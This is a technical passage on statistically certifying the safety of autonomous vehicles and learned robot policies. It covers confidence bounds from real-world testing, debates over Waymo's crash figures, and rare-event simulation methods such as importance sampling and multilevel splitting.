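A manufacturer can exclude an uncertain part of the distribution instead of estimating it. If the 15 m follower doesn't operate on wet roads, its failure probability drops from about 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 100,000. Similarly, Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose that learned components give no output outside the range of conditions that their training data cover. They also suggest separate distributions for different settings, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city, with an extra layer of software to identify the setting.

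The car must then detect when it is about to leave its domain, and rain can start mid-trip. If it fails to detect 1 wet event in 100 and keeps driving, its failure probability rises from 2.5 to about 3.5 in 100,000. This increase is modest, provided that stopping or handing over control is itself safe. A narrower domain also makes the car less useful, and it can't exclude conditions that nobody has thought of.

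### Deliberate attacks

Khan and colleagues list cyber threats among the sources of uncertainty in cyber-physical systems, along with imperfect sensors and changing environments. Unlike bad weather, an attacker can choose x. Someone who knows about the 15 m follower can drive ahead of it and brake at 8 m/s². A crash is then almost certain, whether the failure probability in ordinary traffic is 2.5 in 100,000 or 6 in a billion.

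Past attacks can give a rough idea of how often people attempt them, but attackers look for new weaknesses once engineers have fixed the old ones. The usual response is to define the failure probability for operation without deliberate attacks and to assess security separately. Kaindl and Kramer, for example, distinguish security from safety and apply their probabilities only to safety. Premise 2 is much weaker in a security assessment, because a single failure that an attacker can easily reproduce may be enough to reject a system. Falsification and formal verification suit security assessment well because neither needs the operational distribution.

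Some behaviour falls between ordinary traffic and attack. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car for fun, expecting it to stop, exploits what he knows about the car but does not want to be hit. If people do this often enough for its frequency to be estimated from recordings, a certifier can include it in the operational distribution like any other pedestrian behaviour.

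## Bounding the failure probability by real-world testing

Premise 4 is that engineers can estimate a failure probability with enough confidence to act on it. The most direct way is to run the machine where people will use it and count its failures. This needs no simulator or traffic model, because the machine meets disturbances as often as they occur in real use, but it requires many runs.

### The zero-failure bound

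Suppose a machine completes n independent runs without a failure, and each run has the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. An assessor can rule out every value of p that would have made the record improbable, say with a chance below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper confidence bound after n clean runs.

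A robot arm that completes 50 trials without dropping anything may therefore still fail in up to 5.8% of runs. At that rate, an arm that picked up 50 objects a day in someone's home would drop about three of them.

Failures during the test raise the bound. After one failure, the assessor adds the probability of exactly one failure to that of none and solves

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound on p |
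|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n |

To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, the figure often used for aircraft, a tester needs 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Ten thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours. If one of them failed in that time, the required total would rise to 4.74 billion hours.

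### What 95% confidence means

Suppose a certifier accepts any car that completes 3,000 runs without a failure, as evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A thousand manufacturers each submit a car that fails slightly more often than that. About 50 will pass by luck. If nobody submits a better car, all 50 certificates are wrong, even though the certifier correctly applied a test with 95% confidence every time.

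A 95% confidence level means that an unacceptable car passes the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a car that passed is acceptable can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how good the submitted cars were.

The guarantee also requires the tester to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. A car that fails on average once in 500 runs has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failure at the first attempt. But if the manufacturer may restart the count after every failure, the car can be expected to complete 3,000 clean runs in a row after a total of about 200,000 runs. Restarting is legitimate if the manufacturer has changed the software, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

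### PAC bounds and conformal prediction

The zero-failure bound contains two probabilities, and researchers call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence level, which allows for the chance that the test runs were unrepresentative. "Approximately" refers to the failure probability of up to 3/n that can remain in future runs even if the test runs were representative.

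In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) fit a barrier certificate to observed steps of a system, without knowing its equations of motion. They can then guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ over the sample, that from a share 1 − α₁ of the states in a safe set, the system stays in the set at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − α₂.

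Fitting uses up data. For a certificate with m adjustable parameters, one of the results they rely on requires

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m)

samples to keep the share of violations below α with confidence 1 − β. With α = 0.001, β = 0.05 and ten parameters, N is about 26,000. Testing a claim fixed in advance would take about 3,000 clean samples. The difference is the price of choosing the certificate after seeing the data.

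A guarantee for one step also weakens quickly over a journey. If a controller acts ten times a second and each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, a full minute has only a 55% chance of being safe. Wu and colleagues measure the share of good states by volume, so even if few states are bad, a car could spend much of its time in them. They intend the guarantee for monitoring a system step by step and accept that it does not cover every trajectory.

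Engineers usually want to check several properties on the same runs. With 20 properties, dividing the 5% among them keeps the overall confidence at 95% and only doubles the bound, from 3/n to 6/n. This does not work for an infinite family of properties, such as "the car starts braking within t seconds whenever the gap is below d metres" for every t and d. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) handles such families using the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. The number of runs needed depends on this measure and the desired accuracy, not on how complicated the machine is.

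Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used to limit perception errors, combines the two layers into a single probability. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that this probability is taken over both the earlier runs and the new run. For the robot arm with 50 clean trials, the next run makes 51. If all runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next one is worse than all the others is at most 1/51, or about 2%.

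This figure is lower than the 5.8% from the zero-failure bound because it is an average over every set of 50 trials the tester might have drawn. It gives no assurance about the set the tester did draw. With 100 recorded runs and a target of 95%, about one set in 20 produces a limit that covers less than 91% of new runs. The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so it may hold far less often in rain than in sunshine.

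Lindemann and colleagues use the method while a machine is running. A system that is safe in 99% of runs may currently be in an unsafe one, so their monitor predicts the rest of the run and bounds the prediction's error. They tested the monitor on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the path that a car's planner has chosen for the next four seconds. The method compares predicted distances to other vehicles with the actual distances, and subtracts a correction from new predictions. In a study of 300 recorded driving sessions, the actual distance was at least as large as the corrected prediction in 93.3% to 96.7% of cases, against a target of 90%. When the planner considered a single predicted future, the correction was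 1.43 m, and only 68.7% of paths could be certified not to touch another vehicle. Averaging over the worst predicted futures instead cut the correction to 0.03 m and raised that share to 87.3%. The guarantee assumes that new sessions resemble the recorded ones and that nobody adjusts the planner after calibration.

### The infeasibility arguments

All of these methods need a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/p. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that this makes it infeasible to measure the failure rates required of life-critical software. They also rejected the idea of building several versions and multiplying their failure probabilities, because showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as measuring the combination directly.

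Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees t clean hours, the probability of a further s clean hours is

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and formal proofs, and did not think it could close a gap this large.

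Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to cars in 2016. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

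A car much safer than human drivers can still fail the 275-million-mile test. If it causes half as many deaths per mile as they do, it has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death. If it causes a tenth as many, the chance is 74%.

The number of test miles required also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars match this rate would take 401 million test miles without a critical crash. Koopman and Wagner call such figures optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently.

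### Prior evidence

One way to reduce the real-world testing required is to run most of the tests in simulation. Another is to reject the assumption, built into Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that all failure rates are equally plausible at the start. An assessor who has seen a car's design, proofs and track tests already considers some rates more plausible than others. But a full prior distribution contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and a prior that looks harmless can make the result too optimistic.

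Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ, before road testing, that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this single statement. To claim that the rate is at most p, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

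θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − ε)n)).

The following figures show how many miles the car must drive without a death before the assessor is 95% confident that it is safer than human drivers. They use Kalra and Paddock's human death rate as p and one death per billion miles as ε.

| Confidence before road testing (θ) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | none |

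With a confidence of 50%, the method requires more miles than the classical calculation. It requires fewer only if the assessor is already fairly sure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this method to the questions that Kalra and Paddock asked, and concludes that strong expectations before road testing can substantially reduce the testing needed, although some targets remain infeasible.

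The method's weak point is the justification for θ. Few engineers could defend a value of 90% rather than 80% for a new learned controller, and the formula provides no way to check it. But the method does show how the result depends on θ, so a certifier can ask what supports the 90% and how many miles a lower value would require.

### Milder events and a gradual roll-out

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. If the injury rate reliably predicts the death rate, an assessor can estimate the number of deaths by counting injuries and multiplying by the usual ratio of deaths to injuries.

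But a ratio taken from human crashes may not apply to machines. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars had from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A language model classified the driverless crashes from written reports. The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two.

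The number of deaths per injury can change with the mix of crashes. Machines may cause fewer deaths per injury than human drivers, since they don't drink or speed. But they could also have a rare, usually fatal failure of their own, such as failing to detect a particular kind of trailer at high speed, and a low count of minor injuries would not reveal it.

Interventions by a safety driver are even more common than injuries, but they are a worse guide to safety because a manufacturer can reduce them by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* advises against extrapolating from their trend to claims about safety.

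A fleet can also start small and expand as it builds up a record of safe driving. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini formalised this approach in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. In a simplified version, an assessor is 90% sure that the cars will never cause a fatal crash during the life of the fleet, and otherwise has no idea what their crash rate is. After n miles without a fatal crash, the chance of one in the next n miles is at most 2.6%. This is because a high crash rate would probably have caused a fatal crash already, and a low one probably won't cause one in the next n miles. The fleet can therefore double its total mileage in stages, with a limited risk at each stage.

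This limits the harm the cars are likely to do before anyone discovers a problem, but it does not prove in advance that they are safe enough for mass use. For a large fleet with learned controllers, 90% confidence in "never" is also hard to defend, so the claim would have to cover a shorter period.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven roughly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Waymo's latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June, about 50 million of them since March according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At the pace since March, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but would need more than 40 years to estimate a death rate to within 20%.

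Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. A crash counts whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for any injury are based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes, so chance can't explain a difference of this size. The figure for serious injuries implies three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, which is 13% of 58. If the benchmark is right, the fleet has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, although the exact reduction is uncertain. Waymo doesn't count a case if it hasn't obtained the police report, so the true number may be slightly higher.

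Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no such crashes there. For each city, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the true rate of serious crashes at a chosen confidence level.

| City | Million miles | Highest rate still possible, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
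| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The fleet is clearly better than the benchmark in Los Angeles but barely passes the test in Austin. In Atlanta, a fleet with a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers could easily have had none, as this fleet did.

The rate of fatal crashes is still uncertain. Waymo counts them among serious crashes rather than reporting them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a significant result. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the death rate Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. With one fatal crash, the bound would be 1.7.

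The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

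In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

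ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's current figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results are compatible because they cover different years and the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. An assessor therefore can't apply the reduction for one crash severity to another.

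### Disputes over the human benchmark

With this much mileage, the choice of benchmark matters more than chance for the common outcomes. Waymo has to report any physical contact that causes damage or injury, while drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were comparable with police-reported ones. For injuries, Waymo corrects the human rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

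Comparing crash rates in different units can make an autonomous fleet look worse than it is. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the fleet look almost twice as bad.

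Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from automatic emergency braking, which many new human-driven cars also have. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that partly tests this. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest generation of human-driven cars. Newer human-driven cars therefore do better than average, but the difference is far too small to explain Waymo's lower claims. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but Waymo explains that nobody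 knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, since they have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that 52.1% of driverless-car crashes happened with no passenger on board. Among the more severe crashes, 28.1% of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 65.6% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28.1% figure to 43.8%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This affects how often a crash injures someone, but not how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

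Waymo matches the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to match the time of day. Its comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

The definition of a serious crash can change the result of a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles amount to one per 90 million miles, a higher rate than the New York taxis' one critical crash per 134 million miles. This comparison is probably unfair, because the "critical" injuries in the New York data seem to be a narrower category than the "incapacitating" injuries in Waymo's count. Waymo's own benchmark rate for human drivers is 28 times the taxi rate, and New York's taxi drivers are unlikely to be 28 times as safe as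 other drivers.

The IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. Other operators don't have to publish theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether their cars are as safe. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that the current reporting system is not good enough for monitoring a large-scale expansion.

### Trials of learned robot policies

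Robots that learn manual tasks have no comparable record. Each trial needs a person to reset the objects and judge the result, so researchers run dozens of trials rather than millions. In 2025, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials per task for each policy, or learned controller. They tested the policies in random order and did not tell the people running the trials which policy was in use.

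Fifty trials support only coarse conclusions. If a policy succeeds in 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 66% to 90%. Researchers would need about 290 trials of each policy to have a good chance of telling one with an 80% success rate from one with a 70% success rate. The trials are also less varied than real use, because they usually take place at the same table, under the same lights and with the same few objects.

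Checking the results of an ordinary test as they come in, and stopping once they seem clear, inflates the error rate because each look is another opportunity to be misled by chance. Sequential tests account for repeated looks. The oldest kind keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses, such as a failure probability of 30%, which researchers want to rule out, and one of about 10%, which they expect.

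1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.
3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or one third.
4. The researchers rule out 30% as soon as the score reaches 20.

If the failure probability is 30%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long testing continues. A policy that never fails passes after 12 trials, compared with nine in the zero-failure test. A single failure ends the zero-failure test, but in the sequential test it only adds four or five to the number of successes needed to pass.

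In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), David Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test for comparing two policies. They consider 10 to 50 trials typical of what researchers can run. Their test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods at the same error rate.

Needing a third fewer trials is useful when choosing between two policies, but it makes little difference to a certifier who wants to show a failure probability of at most 1 in a million, since that would take about three million trials without a failure. For robots working near people, most of the evidence will have to come from other sources, such as a verified limit on speed and force.

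### One software for the whole fleet

Fleet testing is possible because the vehicles run essentially the same software. A mile driven by one Waymo car is therefore evidence about all of them. Human drivers differ, so one taxi driver's clean record is little evidence about another driver. But the cars also share weaknesses, so an event that affects one may affect hundreds at the same moment.

This breaks the assumption of independent runs. If failures come ten at a time, as in the snowstorm example, n miles without a failure bound only the rate of batches, at 3/n per mile, so the failure rate can be as high as 30/n. A clean record therefore gives a weaker bound on the expected number of failures when a single event can affect more cars.

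The number of miles driven is almost irrelevant for events that affect a whole city, such as storms, blackouts and network failures, because a thousand cars driving on the same day provide only one day of evidence about them. If a fleet has operated in a city for 1,000 days without a city-wide failure, the assessor can rule out only a failure rate higher than about one in 333 days. Adding cars does not improve this bound, but operating in more cities does, as long as the same event doesn't strike all of them.

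One example occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo later said that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that they sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee. The cars sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

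A test of a single car at a dark traffic light would probably have gone well, because an employee would have answered its request for help promptly. The failure depended on how many other cars needed help at the same time, so its probability rose with the size of the fleet. An assessor who extrapolates from a small fleet to a large one would miss this, even with a perfect estimate for each car.

The blackout would also barely affect a crash rate, because a car that blocks a junction has not hit anyone, though it can still delay an ambulance. Philip Koopman, quoted by Infobae, argues that aggregate safety figures can understate such traffic jams and unusual cases. To include them, a certifier has to define blocking the road as a failure and count how many cars do it at once.

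## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulated run takes little computing time and endangers nobody, so testers can do far more runs in simulation than on the road. They can also choose the circumstances of each run, which they can't do in ordinary traffic. Methods for estimating rare failures simulate dangerous circumstances more often than they occur in reality, then correct the estimate for this. The estimate is for a simulated car in simulated traffic, so its usefulness for the real car depends on how faithful the simulation is.

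### Plain random simulation

The simplest method draws N disturbances from the operational distribution, simulates each one and reports the share of runs that fail. The typical error of this share, relative to the true failure probability, is about 1/√(N × P_fail). For a relative error of e, an analyst therefore needs about

N ≈ 1/(P_fail × e²)

runs. Since N × P_fail is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% always takes about 100 failures, however rare they are.

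When the leader's braking is normally distributed (mean 3 m/s², standard deviation 1 m/s²), the 15 m follower fails in about 2.5 out of 100,000 events. Estimating this rate to within 10% takes about 4 million runs. O'Kelly and colleagues report simulation speeds of up to 30 times real time per processor. At that speed, 4 million ten-second events take about 15 days on one processor, or under four hours on a hundred. If each run takes a minute, as it can when the simulator draws camera images, the same study takes more than seven years on one processor.

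### Importance sampling

Almost all of those 4 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling replaces the operational distribution p with another distribution q that produces more failures, and gives each run the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

A failing run counts as its weight and a safe run as zero. The estimate is the average over all N runs:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}.

If q produces a disturbance 1,000 times as often as p does, the disturbance gets a weight of 1/1,000, which cancels the oversampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the study equals P_fail. This holds as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

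The ideal q produces only failures, with the same relative frequencies as in use. Each weight is then exactly P_fail, so a single run gives the right answer. Building this sampler requires already knowing the failure set and its probability, so practical methods try to approximate it.

In the braking example, an analyst can draw the leader's braking from a normal distribution centred on the failure threshold of 7.06 m/s², again with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The weight is

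w(b) = e^(−(b−3)²/2) / e^(−(b−7.06)²/2).

| Leader brakes at (m/s²) | Outcome | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no collision | 0.019 | 0 |
| 7.1 | collision | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 8 | collision | 0.0000058 | 0.0000058 |
| 9 | collision | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

About half of the runs now end in a collision, and about 460 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs nearly 9,000 times as many. Centring the sampler on 9 m/s² would produce even more collisions but require about 2,900 runs for the same error, because it would rarely draw values just above 7.06 m/s², where most of the failure probability lies.

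### A failure region that the sampler misses

Suppose low sun blinds the follower's detector in 1 in 10,000 braking events, however hard the leader brakes, and the follower then always crashes. The true failure probability is now about 12.5 in 100,000, five times as high as before.

An analyst who doesn't know about the glare uses the same sampler. It changes only how hard the leader brakes, so glare still appears in 1 run out of 10,000. About 96% of 460-run studies contain no glare, and in those studies the estimated crash probability is about 2.5 in 100,000, with a reported relative error of about 10%. The analyst calculates that error from the spread of the weights in the sample, so it doesn't account for the glare crashes missing from the sample.

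Even a run with glare seldom corrects the estimate. Glare usually coincides with hard braking, for which the weight is tiny, so in most cases the run raises the estimate by less than a tenth. The method is still unbiased, but only because a very few studies produce estimates that are far too high. If glare coincided with ordinary braking of 3 m/s², that run would have a weight of about 3,800 and add about 8 to the estimate of a probability that can't exceed 1.

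Plain sampling avoids this problem because 4 million runs would contain about 400 glare crashes. An analyst who knows about the glare can also fix the importance sampler by simulating glare with ordinary braking in half of the runs and using the other half for hard braking. About 70 runs would then give a relative error of 10%. The danger therefore comes from not knowing all the ways the car can fail, which are hard to identify when the controller is learned.

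Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in a simple general case, where a single normally distributed disturbance causes failures at both extremes but the sampler is centred on only one. With a realistic number of runs, the estimate settles near the probability of failure at that extreme alone, and the reported error stays small. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in a longer account, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal the mistake.

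### Learning the sampler with the cross-entropy method

The failure threshold of a real system is seldom known in advance, so the analyst has to find a good sampler by trial. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current sampler, starting with the operational distribution.
2. Rank the runs by a safety score, such as the smallest gap, and keep the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1%.
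3. Fit a new sampler to those runs, using the weights to correct for the current one.
4. Repeat until the sampler produces enough failures, then estimate the failure probability from a fresh batch.

In the braking example without glare, the braking rate in the hardest-braking 1% of the first 1,000 runs is above about 5.3 m/s² and averages about 5.7 m/s². A second sampler centred on 5.7 m/s² produces a collision in about 8% of runs. The weighted average braking rate in those collisions is about 7.3 m/s², so the third sampler is centred there, close to the best position. When the example includes glare, the method can easily go wrong at the start, because a first batch of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no runs with glare.

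O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a much larger problem in 2018. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, where a car with a learned controller drove among five other vehicles. About 500 numbers described each run, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 settings for the other drivers' behaviour. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

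They first tested a controller that relied mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. These are the results for a threshold of 0.14 seconds:

| Method | Runs to learn the sampler | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous runs per million (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | – | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | – | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 500,000 | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

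With 100,000 runs for the estimate, the learned sampler gave a smaller error than plain sampling. But learning the sampler took additional runs, and plain sampling with all 600,000 would have estimated this one figure with a standard error of about 4.5 per million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

The second controller steered using camera images, and each run took about 15 times as long, so the researchers used only 20,000 runs to learn the sampler and 50,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, they estimated 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million, against 113 ± 46 from 50,000 runs of plain sampling. This improvement in precision remains after counting the 20,000 runs used for learning. Across their experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

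In the camera results, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds, and at one of them it was less than half the plain estimate (190 against 432 per million). The sampler would produce this pattern if it missed one kind of dangerous run. Chance could too, particularly because a run below the strictest threshold counts toward all four estimates.

The gain was so much smaller than in the braking example partly because of the number of variables. The weight of a run is a product with a factor for each independent variable, so small changes to many variables add up. Shifting 500 independent normal variables by a tenth of a standard deviation each makes the average squared weight

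e^(500 × 0.1²) = e^5 ≈ 148,

where 1 would mean that all weights are equal. A few runs then dominate the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their sampler close to the operational distribution to avoid such instability, which also limited how many failures it could produce. They left methods that cope better with many variables to future work.

The shape of the sampling distribution also affects the estimate. Arief and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional problem whose failure set has two important regions. When they sampled from a single normal distribution, the estimates were about 50% too low, even though the reported error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions gave good results. The researchers knew there were two regions, but someone testing a learned controller doesn't know how many components the mixture needs.

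### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If γ₁, γ₂ and so on are increasingly dangerous levels, ending with failure, then

P_fail = P(reach γ₁) × P(reach γ₂ given γ₁) × … × P(fail given the last level).

The analyst simulates a batch of runs and keeps, say, the most dangerous tenth. The least dangerous run kept sets a danger level. The analyst then copies the kept runs and changes each copy slightly, accepting or rejecting the changes so that the copies follow the operational distribution among runs that reach this level. The analyst repeats these steps with the next, higher level.

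The braking example without glare needs five levels. If the copies at each level were independent, about 20,000 runs in total would give a relative error of 10%. That is far more runs than the best importance sampler needs but 200 times fewer than plain sampling needs, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a sampling distribution.

In practice, copies resemble their parents, so if all the survivors of one level involve hard braking, small changes may never lead to a glare event. In the two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Theorists have shown that some versions of splitting are unbiased and that their errors follow a normal distribution in the limit, but the size of the error depends on how well the copies spread out. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof of efficiency that accounts for this spread.

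In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with a gradual preference for danger. At step k, they multiply the density of every run that is still safe by

e^(−βₖ × margin),

where the margin is the distance between the run's safety score and the failure threshold. As βₖ grows, safe runs become rarer in the sample. The method uses the slope of the safety score to move runs towards failure. A neural network reshapes the space at each step so that neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. The product of these ratios, with a final correction for the runs that are still safe, is the failure probability.

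They compared the methods on six systems, giving each method the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the system.

| System | Variables | Failures per million | Error of plain sampling | Error of splitting | Error of neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem | 2 | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Hill-climbing car | 2 | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
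| Rocket 2 | 100 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car 1 | 24 | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car 2 | 24 | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The errors are typical relative values over ten trials. For the racing cars, they include only random variation, because even 2 million plain runs were too few to determine the true values precisely.

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failure region has an irregular shape. Other researchers had formally verified this car's neural network controller for runs that start from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and it failed in 16 of every million runs.

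Average performance is a poor guide to rare failures. The two racing cars had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899 points, but the first was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous run. The rocket results were useful for design. The engineers wanted a failure rate below 10 per million in landings where 100 variables described the gusts of wind. In a direct comparison of methods, plain sampling could not determine whether rocket 1 met this target, but neural bridge sampling showed that it did not.

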